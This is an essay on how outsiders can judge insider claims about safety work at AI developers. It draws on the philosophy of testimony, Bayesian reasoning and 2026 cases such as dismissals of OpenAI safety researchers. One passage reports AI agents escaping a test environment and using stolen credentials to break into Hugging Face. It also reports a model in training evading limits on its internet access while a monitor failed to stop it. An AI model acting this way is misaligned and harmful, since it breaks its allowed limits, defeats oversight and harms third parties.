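# How outsiders should weigh insider claims about safety practices at AI developers

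## Who counts as an insider, and what insiders claim

Insider claims about AI safety are statements by people who work or have worked at an AI developer about what it does to find and limit the dangers of its models. Some are accusations, for example that managers cut a test short or broke a promise. Others are assurances that the safety work is being done properly. Most people who hear these claims, such as voters, journalists, investors and legislators, cannot check them from inside the company, so they have to decide how much to trust them.

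An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member with non-public knowledge of an AI developer. An outsider is anyone who must judge a claim without access to the company's people, records or systems. Many insiders never resign in public, including contract workers who label chatbot conversations and press officers. Outside evaluators are a borderline case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about a security incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The research organisations' staff temporarily saw some of what insiders see, but did not belong to the company.

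### What developers do about safety, and how much of it shows

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models. Before it releases one, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computers, and for a tendency to act against instructions. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities they regard as dangerous and the safeguards they will add before releasing a model that has them. With a major model they also publish a safety report, often called a system card, which describes the tests and the risks. Security staff guard the models against theft and try to keep them inside their test environments. Monitoring software tracks what a model does and often scans its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works toward an answer. The company also decides how many people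 do this work and whether they can delay a release.

Outsiders can read the framework and the safety report, and they can try the released model. The reports are sometimes unflattering. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its newest model showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted. But the company chooses what goes in the report, so a reader cannot tell how many days the testers had, or what they asked for and did not get, unless the company mentions it.

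Staffing changes and security failures are even harder for outsiders to see. In early 2026, OpenAI moved the seven employees of its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity, to other teams. The public learned of it some weeks later from an exclusive in Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Security failures become public when the company or a victim discloses them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI tightened its controls and then chose to disclose another failure, in which a model in training got round the limits on its internet access and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as designed. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*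 (2026), a column by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes this second failure.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an engineer leaves a developer and tells a reporter that the tests on the last model took five days, that under the contract staff who criticise the company lose their shares, that the culture is careless, and that this will end in disaster. Real insiders make claims of all four kinds, and outsiders can hope to check some much more thoroughly than others.

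"The tests took five days" describes an event, so anyone with access to calendars, computing logs and colleagues' memories could check it quickly. An outsider lacks that evidence but at least knows what to ask for. The problem is usually the wording. The claim would be true but misleading if five days was only the length of the final round, which followed two months of testing on a nearly finished version.

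Claims about a document are the easiest to check, because insiders can share the document itself. Someone who has it doesn't need to trust the person who passed it on, as long as the text is genuine, complete and still in force. In 2025 an anonymous Meta employee was the source for a Reuters story about an internal policy of about 200 pages, which allowed the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case summaries by a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. Outsiders who don't have the text lose much of this advantage. Even short public remarks change as people repeat them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported his warning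 that the leading laboratories were "gaming with our lives", while TechCrunch reported the word as "gambling".

Calling a culture careless is a judgement that can't be checked against a log. Two honest colleagues can live through the same month and disagree, because one compares the company with other software firms and the other with an airline. An outsider can still ask which events the judgement rests on. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company's "culture is broken". One of his grounds, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. Personnel files would show whether OpenAI employed such people,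 but not whether their absence amounts to a broken culture.

Forecasts are the hardest insider claims to check. Mikita Balesni, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. No existing record could confirm or refute that figure. The only outcome people could live to observe is humanity's survival, and a 10% estimate may have been reasonable even then. An outsider can examine the reasons for the forecast and the forecaster's record on smaller questions that resolve sooner. Inside knowledge helps only to the extent that the forecast depends on facts the company has kept private, and many arguments about catastrophe depend on premises that anyone can inspect.

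Most real statements mix the four. Robinson's essay contained reports of what he had seen at work, a verdict on the culture and a warning about where larger failures would lead. A reader who is convinced that he described his colleagues' backgrounds correctly has some evidence about the verdict, but less about the warning.

Reassurances from a company are insider claims too, and they also divide into claims about events and judgements. Replying to Robinson, the OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This is a claim about events, and outsiders can check part of it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1, which it found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. But one cancelled release does not establish a practice, and an unreliable product is a commercial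 problem as well as a safety problem. Pusateri also said that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, which is the company's judgement of its own conduct.

### Access, sincerity and competence

Any kind of insider claim can go wrong on access, sincerity or competence. Access is how the speaker came to know something, whether by taking part, by seeing documents, by hearsay or by inference. Sincerity is whether the speaker believes what they say. Competence is whether they can correctly interpret what they saw.

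In the earlier example of five days of testing, the engineer who ran the tests has direct access, a colleague in sales who heard about them over lunch has hearsay, and someone who noticed only that the release came a week after training ended is inferring. Any of them might be lying or sincere. A company lawyer who reads "testing, five days" in a project calendar has good access to the calendar, but may misread the entry if she doesn't know that automated tests had been running for weeks before. Access, honesty and correct interpretation are separate, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

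How much an insider's access, competence and sincerity each matter depends on the kind of claim. For a simple event, access and sincerity matter most, since counting days, for example, takes little expertise. A forecast requires a great deal of competence, and sincerity shows only that the speaker is really worried.

Careful insiders distinguish what they know from what they infer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak to the reasons behind all of his colleagues' resignations, but suspected that they shared his belief that the company was not ready for what it was building. In the same interview he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. He presented the remark about his colleagues' motives as inference. Companies seldom make this distinction in their statements. A spokesperson is an insider, but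 often passes on what others in the company have said without saying who they were or what they had seen.

### What filters the claims that reach the public

Outsiders hear a biased sample of what insiders know. The most general reason is that employees must keep their company's technology and plans secret, though they may be free to voice opinions. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 three OpenAI safety researchers were posting openly on X. Balesni gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, Jasmine Wang wrote about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself, and Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. These are forecasts and judgements, and none of them gives the date of a test or the text of a policy. If this pattern is general, secrecy filters out the claims that outsiders could check. Some departing employees have also signed non-disparagement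 agreements, promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known case.

An employee who holds shares in the company loses money if criticism lowers its value, and gains if reassurance raises it. People who have already sold their shares are freer to talk, but they face a different suspicion. 爱范儿 reported that when Robinson's essay came out, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Others replied that people without money do not dare to speak, and that having enough money to speak candidly does not make a statement false. The reply is sound within limits, since a shareholding can affect a speaker's sincerity but doesn't show an outsider what the speaker saw.

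Companies also try to identify employees who leak information. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation, though according to Silicon UK it was not clear what they had supposedly leaked. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI's summary of that report, the team gave the tool access to internal Slack messages, email and documents and fed it published news articles. The tool compared the articles with the internal material to identify which employees had had access to the leaked information. The story relies on a single anonymous source, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the method puts people who leak precise information at the greatest risk. An article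 that quotes a memo narrows the search to the people who have seen it, perhaps six, whereas hundreds may think the company is careless.

Fear of exposure pushes insiders towards anonymity, which leaves outsiders knowing less about their access and competence. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as concerning AI safety, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. The group chose the cases itself and applies the safety label loosely, since the 16 include a stalled data-centre project and the award of a Pentagon contract. Its figures still show how much the number of anonymous sources can vary, from one person in some stories to more than 30 in another.

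### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Dismissal is the most severe of these pressures, and a recent case at OpenAI shows how little an outsider may be able to establish about a dismissal. On 1 October 2026 the company said that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specific act. The company later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

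The three describe the dismissals differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the dismissals a pretext. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three's joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

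News reports differ on whether OpenAI tied the dismissals to the outside evaluators. Forlini wrote that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the communication with METR. The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an external evaluator. According to NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI told the broadcaster that the mishandling "went beyond" such work.

Both sides have a reputation to protect, and the same questions apply to both. The three know firsthand what they did and what their managers told them, but they are inferring other people's motives when they call the dismissals a pretext. OpenAI has the records of its investigation, but "mishandled" is a judgement about events it has not named. Wang's account is the easiest to check, since a request to the IT department and a message to an executive would both be dated.

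Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team and then served as its chief futurist, objected to how little detail the company had made public. He had left in July, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his exit among several from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. In a post that 爱范儿 carried in Chinese translation, he said he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets as they pleased. But he thought the kind of information the researchers had allegedly mishandled was very important, because only that could show whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified. His argument does not depend on inside knowledge of the case, so his distance from the case does not weaken the argument.

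The three also wrote that the affair had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI had to guess where the line was. The claim about fear is partly hearsay from people who had just left. The argument about the line is stronger because, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissal, staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe. A research leader at OpenAI answered in an internal memo, which the company shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

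Some insiders do speak out. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that summer to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and Robinson's essay appeared within days of the dismissals. But the signatories were protected by their numbers, and Robinson had already resigned, so neither example shows how readily a current employee, acting alone, would report that a particular test had not been done.

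## When someone's word is a reason to believe: the philosophy of testimony

When only one employee reports that colleagues skipped a test, and she has no documents, the public has little to go on except her word. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning a person's statement offered as a reason to believe what it says. Most of them agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, including most of what they know about history and science, but they disagree about how and when people learn from it, as Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony*.

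The engineer who says that the tests on her company's last model took five days is a stranger to an outsider who reads this in a newspaper and may never hear from her again. Whether the outsider may reasonably believe her depends on what a hearer needs before trusting a speaker, and philosophers have defended several answers.

### Hume and the demand for grounds

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons must ultimately come from the hearer's own perception, memory and inference. Trust in testimony then reduces to trust in these other sources, hence the name.

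The position goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that no one could discover by pure reasoning that reports match facts. People rely on witnesses because they have usually found them accurate. Experience has also taught them that memory is fairly dependable, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that liars feel shame when caught. A careful hearer should therefore trust each kind of report only as far as experience supports it. Hume was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, are few, "have an interest in what they affirm", or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. He also held that unusual events need stronger testimony, so he thought an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports of it, although they were true.

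C. A. J. Coady raised the best-known objection to Hume's standard in his book *Testimony* (1992). To learn from experience that people generally tell the truth, a hearer has to check what they say, and most checks rely on somebody else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example of this circle in which a hearer confirms Alice's report by asking Bill, confirms Bill's reliability by asking Carly, and then has to go back to Alice or ask a fourth person. People also don't have time to check a fair sample of claims about medicine or history in person. If Hume's standard were right, they would rarely be justified in believing what others told them.

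Some reductionists answer that the evidence is easier to get than Coady supposed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tentatively suggested that small children acquire it, because they can see that an adult who mentions a cat is looking at one. Local reductionists instead give up on proving that testimony in general is reliable and ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

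By either standard, the engineer's claim starts out weak. The outsider has no experience of her reports and can't rely on shame, one of Hume's supports for trust, because shame restrains liars only if they expect to be caught. Hume's ideal witnesses had a great deal to lose and described events so public that a lie was bound to come out. A false statement about a closed company may never come out, whether the engineer or the press office makes it. A claim that names dates, files and colleagues is somewhat better, because it gives others more chances to expose a falsehood.

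### The right to believe by default

Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that God or nature had given people a disposition to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, along with some sense of when to withhold belief. He thought people could start by trusting testimony, just as they trust their eyes without first proving that eyesight is reliable.

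Coady added what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists as the argument from comprehensibility. Suppose explorers met a community whose reports bore no regular relation to the facts. The explorers could never work out what the words meant, since people learn a language by matching sentences to circumstances. So a practice of reporting that was mostly false could not be understood as reporting. This may show that testimony as a whole can't be worthless, but it gives no assurance about a particular company, whose staff could mislead the public for years and still be understood.

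Tyler Burge's version, in "Content Preservation" (1993), applies to single statements. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything they understand that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Burge did not base the entitlement on experience. As Anna-Sara Malmgren's "A Priori Testimony Revisited" (2013) explains, his argument rests on two default entitlements, to rely on one's own understanding and to rely on the rationality of the source. The idea is that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational being, and that reason tends towards truth.

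The standard objection is that the principle permits gullibility. A reader could believe a random blogger just because they have no evidence against the blog. A perfectly rational speaker may also have something to gain by misleading people. The philosopher Nick Byrd, in *Sexual Harassment Accusations & The Acceptance Principle*, applied the principle to a case close to the engineer's. Someone accuses a public figure of sexual misconduct, and the audience knows only their names and the charge. Byrd wrote that the principle suggests the audience can accept the accusation. But if the accused denies it, the audience has the same default entitlement to accept the denial. Goldman noted that default principles are "of no help whatever" when two speakers contradict each other, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. An outsider is in that position when the engineer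 says five days and the company says three weeks.

Defenders of the default reply that it always depended on the absence of defeaters, which are pieces of information that cancel a reason to believe. In one of Goldman's examples, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears somebody describe the make and colour of each passing car. He may well be entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) distinguishes two strengths of defeater. Some are strong evidence that a belief is false, as a testing log showing three weeks of work would be for the engineer's claim. Others only remove the right to presume that a claim is true. Someone who learns that the engineer is suing the company has no evidence yet about the number of days, but can no longer take her word without looking further.

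Defeaters of the weaker kind are common in disputes about AI developers, because the people who speak often have money at stake, owe the company secrecy or loyalty, or contradict one another. A defeater can also lose its force. If the engineer had reported the short tests to her manager months before she fell out with the company, there would be little reason to suspect that she invented them for the lawsuit.

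### Monitoring the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker rejected the default of trusting what people say, calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Every competent speaker of a language knows that lies and honest mistakes are common. If a significant share of reports are false, it is unreasonable to infer that a report is true merely because someone made it. As a local reductionist, Fricker asks hearers to assess the particular speaker, not to prove that people in general are truthful.

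On Fricker's account, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Competence here includes the speaker's access to the relevant facts. Fricker asked hearers to stay alert during the exchange so that they would notice any signs of dishonesty or error, but she did not demand the vetting that a security service carries out. Much of this alertness is unconscious, and a hearer may be able to explain her distrust only by saying that she didn't like the look of the speaker.

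An alert hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere if there is no sign of duplicity. The hearer may assume competence by default only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, or what they had for breakfast. The engineer's statement that she spent Monday to Friday of last week running tests is close to this kind, but a hearer needs specific reasons to think she can judge whether five days was dangerously short.

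The most serious objection comes from psychological research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber cite evidence that people are bad at telling when a statement is false. If so, a hearer who watches for signs of lying may do little better than one who simply trusts, and requiring successful monitoring would leave people with far less justified belief than they suppose. Other researchers, including Dan Sperber, dispute this interpretation of the evidence. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, holds that conceding that reliable belief does not need monitoring would force a major revision of the theory.

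The objection hardly matters for an outsider, who usually can't observe the speaker's manner. The outsider reads two quoted sentences from the engineer in an article, and a written reply from the company that several people may have edited. But another part of Fricker's method works for written statements. She thought that a hearer's main task is to explain why the speaker said what she did, and that the explanation usually shows whether the speaker is trustworthy. The engineer may have said five days because it was five days, because she misread a schedule, or because she wanted to hurt her former manager. Each explanation predicts something different about what else she would say and to whom.

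Fricker also advised hearers to decide how trustworthy a speaker is on a matter before weighing her word against the reasons to think the claim unlikely. Otherwise a hearer who admires the company will judge the engineer unreliable simply because she criticised it.

### What the speaker has to contribute

Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), argues that the speaker must in fact be reliable and that the hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make belief not irrational. To show that the hearer needs reasons, she imagines a person who sees some aliens drop a notebook, which seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Nothing counts against the report, but the reader has no idea whether these aliens are honest, so believing them seems irrational. If hearers had a default right to believe what they are told, believing the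 report would be acceptable. Perrine (2014), in *In defense of non-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argues that the counterexample fails.

Outsiders know much more about software engineers than about aliens. They know that engineers run tests, that staff notice how long the tests take, and often that a named person worked at the company. So they can meet Lackey's minimum for the engineer in the newspaper. They may not be able to meet it for an unsigned post from an account that only claims to belong to an employee.

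The requirement on the speaker is more controversial, because the hearer may be unable to tell whether the speaker meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that critics use against this requirement. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells a driver that one highway is jammed, and Umar, who is not, tells him that another is clear. The driver has no reason to trust one over the other, so it seems odd to say that he is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Defenders can answer with a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma believes her friend Fred, who has always been truthful, but this time he has invented a story that happens to be true. Wilma has reasoned faultlessly and still does not know what happened. Similarly, however carefully an outsider assesses a report about a company, whether the resulting belief is well founded still depends on the source.

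Lackey also argued that a speaker can pass on knowledge without having it. A teacher who rejects evolution but follows the textbook can teach her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. A press officer is often in a similar position. She may have no view on whether the tests were adequate, but her statement can still be accurate if the testing team supplied it and nobody changed its meaning.

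Safety reports are also difficult to assess because they are the testimony of a group. The standard example in philosophy is a United Nations population commission whose 2002 report combined findings from many researchers. Before the report appeared, no member believed the combined result or had evidence for it, since each knew only a part. A developer's safety report can be written the same way, with one team covering cyberattacks and another biological weapons. It is then more useful to ask who supplied each part and whether anyone who could change the text wanted a particular conclusion. Asking whether the author is sincere makes little sense when the report has no single author.

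### Choosing between rival experts

Outsiders often hear conflicting claims from two people who both know more than they do. The engineer says five days was too short, while the head of testing says it was plenty. Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert too, and identified five possible sources of evidence.

Goldman began with the arguments that the experts give. Many of their premises are what he called esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot assess them, but a layperson can still follow the debate. If the engineer rebuts each point from the head of testing, who never manages to rebut hers, that is some indication that she knows more. Goldman warned that quick and smooth answers can come from coaching. In a dispute between an insider and a developer, either side may also have a good answer that it can't publish. The company may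 be protecting security details, and the engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than it would be between two scientists at a conference.

Agreement among other experts supports a claim only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. A guru doesn't become more credible because his followers agree with him, and a rumour doesn't become more credible by being repeated. Ten colleagues who heard about the five days from the engineer add no support to her claim unless at least one of them checked the schedule.

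Outsiders can easily find other experts' appraisals of many named researchers, including degrees and professional posts. These appraisals are evidence of a researcher's competence, but not of their access to inside information.

Evidence of interests and biases is also fairly easy to find. Goldman cited a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He added that bias can affect a whole field, for instance when researchers exaggerate their findings to attract funding. In disputes about AI safety, both sides usually have interests at stake. The head of testing has a salary and perhaps shares, and the engineer may have a lawsuit or a new job at an organisation that raises money by warning about AI. How far such motives distort reports is an empirical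 question, which a later section takes up.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best source of evidence. A layperson can assess an expert's track record because statements that only experts can judge today may become checkable by anyone later. In 2000 it took an astronomer to say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, an insider who says in March that her company will release its next model without a safety report earns some credit if it does so in May. But few insiders make enough checkable statements to have a track record. Companies regularly publish promises and release dates, so an outsider can usually learn more about a company's past accuracy than about its critic's.

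*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that such cues won't reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. This criticism is strong when the dispute is over whether five days of testing was enough, but weaker when it is over whether the tests took five days. The latter dispute resembles a case Goldman used for comparison, in which a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. An outsider can likewise ask whether the engineer worked on the testing team that month, and needs no knowledge of machine learning to understand the answer.

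### Named and anonymous speakers

So far we have treated a person's statement as evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this leaves out something essential. On his account, a speaker who tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews opens with an example: Sang-Hee says that a store closes early, and the listener believes her and changes plans. For Moran, the listener is relying on Sang-Hee as well as on a fact about what people like her tend to say. Her assurance counts as a reason only because she intended it to, unlike a fingerprint, which shows that someone was in a shop even if they didn't mean to leave it.

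This assurance view seems to explain why people prefer named sources. An engineer who signs her statement is answerable to everyone who reads it. An anonymous source has usually given her word to a reporter, who knows who she is and can hold her to it. The newspaper then assures readers that she exists and was in a position to know. Readers therefore rely on both her assurance to the reporter and the newspaper's assurance to them.

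Lackey's main objection to the assurance view further reduces the difference. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend has assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the friend equally well, she has as much reason to believe it as you do. An outsider who reads a leaked internal message is in Evelyn's position. The writer gave the public no assurance, and the message may be more credible because the writer was not trying to influence the public.

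Naming the speaker gives readers more evidence. They can look up her job and earlier statements, former colleagues can contradict her, and she stands to lose her reputation if she lied. An anonymous speaker can provide nearly as much evidence if the reporter has verified her position and describes it precisely. Moran's emphasis on responsibility is still useful in one respect, because he thought an assurance has its value only if the speaker gives it freely. Praise from an employee whose contract forbids criticism has much less value as an assurance, since she was not free to say the opposite.

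### Prejudice and the "disgruntled" ex-employee

Hearers can also go wrong by trusting too little. Miranda Fricker (a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker) described testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central cases involve prejudice about social identity, such as race or sex. In one, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man who is telling the truth. The jurors treat him unjustly and also reach a false conclusion about what happened.

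Calling a critic a disgruntled former employee also lowers her credibility, but that is not always unjust. Resentment gives a person an interest in what she says, and Elizabeth Fricker observed that emotional involvement can make a generally trustworthy person less reliable. If an outsider knows that the company refused the engineer a promotion in May and that she first complained about the tests in June, some caution is fair, especially about her account of her managers' motives. That caution does not extend to a genuine testing schedule, if she produces one.

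Discounting a former employee's word becomes a prejudice when the listener has no evidence of a grudge and infers one because she left and criticised the company. By that reasoning, no former employee could criticise a company credibly, because the criticism itself would count against her. Even real anger can be misleading evidence, since people are often angry about the thing they report. Former employees are not a social group that faces prejudice throughout life, so discounting someone's word just for being a former employee is at most a marginal case of what Miranda Fricker had in mind. It is much closer to her central cases if listeners discount the word of a woman or a foreign contractor more readily than that of a senior man with the same complaint.

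People who offer reassurance can also be dismissed unfairly. A current employee who says the tests were thorough draws a salary from the company, and it is reasonable to take that into account. But dismissing her as a mouthpiece without asking what she saw is no more justified than dismissing her former colleague as bitter.

### Where the theories meet

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree most over strangers the hearer knows nothing about, such as a passer-by who gives directions in a foreign city. Outsiders seldom hear about AI developers under those conditions. They usually know that the speaker has something to gain or lose and that someone else with inside knowledge disagrees. For an anti-reductionist, that is enough to suspend the default right to believe, which reductionists never accepted. Both would therefore look for reasons to trust this speaker on this point, and Lackey's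 account also requires the hearer to have some such reasons. On all three views, the hearer needs such reasons to believe the company's denial too.

A lack of trust in a speaker is not a reason to believe the opposite of what they say under any of these theories. An outsider who decides that the engineer's word is not enough has learned nothing about how long the tests lasted. They may have taken five days, and the schedule would settle the question equally quickly for an anti-reductionist and a follower of Hume.

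## How much a report should change an outsider's estimate

An outsider who has some reason to trust a speaker still has to decide how much. If he doubts that a company skimped on its tests, her accusation might shift his estimate only a little, or it might convince him. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the shift from his estimate before the report and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false.

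### One report

Consider an invented case. A developer releases a model, and a former evaluator says publicly that the company cut its safety tests short. She is the only member of the testing team who has left, so for now nobody else is likely to speak. Before hearing her, an outsider put the chance that the company had cut the tests short at 20%. As odds, that is 1 to 4, or 0.25. The outsider thinks such a report would appear with probability 0.30 if the accusation were true, since most people in her position keep quiet, and with probability 0.03 if it were false, since a few people lie or make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.03, or 10. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

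new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 releases like this one, the company cuts the tests short in 200, and 60 of those lead to a report. The other 800 lead to 24 false reports. So 60 of the 84 reports, or 71%, are true.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the same report, a reader who began at 5% would end at about 34%, and one who began at 50% would end at 91%. The two readers could agree about the evaluator and still disagree about the company. Hume's view that unusual events need stronger testimony follows from the same arithmetic.

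A base rate here means the share of claims of a given kind that prove true, so it corresponds to the 60 in 84, not the original 20%. Later sections give measured base rates for tips to securities regulators and for False Claims Act suits. These rates already take into account that somebody made a claim, so an outsider who starts from one and then multiplies the odds by 10 counts the report twice.

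Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for accusations against AI developers. If the outsider can only place it between 3 and 30, the estimate after the report lies between 43% and 88%. That range is wide, but no estimate within it justifies dismissing the evaluator or treating the matter as settled.

### Motives and denials

*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes a witness by how often she reports something when it is true and how often she reports it when it is false. Its measure of her reliability on a particular report depends only on the ratio of the second rate to the first. If she never makes a false report, a listener can believe her completely, even if she rarely speaks. If the two rates are equal, her report should not change the listener's estimate, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral.

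A motive therefore matters only if it makes false reports more likely relative to true ones. Suppose the evaluator resents her old manager, and her resentment doubles her chance of speaking, from 0.30 to 0.60 if the accusation is true and from 0.03 to 0.06 if it is false. The ratio is still 10 and the estimate is still 71%. If the resentment instead leaves the chance of a true report at 0.30 but raises the chance of a false one to 0.15, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate to 33%. Resentment could have either effect, since it may give someone the nerve to report what she saw or tempt her to exaggerate it.

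The same calculation applies to the company's reply. Suppose the probability that the company would say it completed the tests is 0.95 if it did and 0.80 if it didn't. Its denial then lowers the outsider's estimate only from 71% to 68%, because a company that had cut the tests short would probably have issued the same statement. If severe legal penalties for false denials reduced the 0.80 to 0.10, the denial would lower the estimate to about 21%.

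### A second report

Now a second evaluator leaves and makes the same accusation. If her report is independent and equally strong, the odds rise from 2.5 to 25, and the estimate to about 96%. Independence has a precise meaning here. If the company did cut the tests short, the first report must not make the second any more or less likely, and the same must hold if it did not. For a claim with a starting probability of *h*, and *n* independent witnesses who all assert it, Bovens and Hartmann's model gives:

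probability after *n* reports = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *x*ⁿ)

Here *x*, the chance of a false report divided by the chance of a true one, is 0.1 for each evaluator. A third independent report would bring the estimate above 99%.

Bovens and Hartmann use a murder mystery to describe two ways witnesses can fail to be independent. One source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports means little if the three sources conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Former evaluators can fail in the second way without ever speaking to each other. For example, two who read "testing, five days" in the same calendar and missed the earlier rounds would make the same mistake.

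A second evaluator who only repeats what the first told her adds almost nothing. She might have refused to repeat something she knew to be false, so her report may have a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. At 1.1, it raises the estimate from 71% to 73%. Many real cases fall between repetition and an independent report. For example, the first accusation may encourage others to come forward. A second might then appear with probability 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, in which case it would raise the estimate from 71% to 83%. The two women's friendship does not by itself make their reports dependent, as long as each describes what she saw and would have done so regardless of the other.

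Witnesses can disagree without any of them lying. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, describes equally reliable witnesses who report the colours of balls taken from a box of unknown contents. After two witnesses report white balls, a listener should be about 95% confident in each of them. If a third then reports a black ball, confidence in each of the first two falls to 83%, and confidence in the third is 76%. The third witness is still fairly credible because the box may hold both colours. Similarly, an evaluator who reports hurried tests and a colleague who reports thorough ones may both be telling the truth about different models.

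### Reports that fit together

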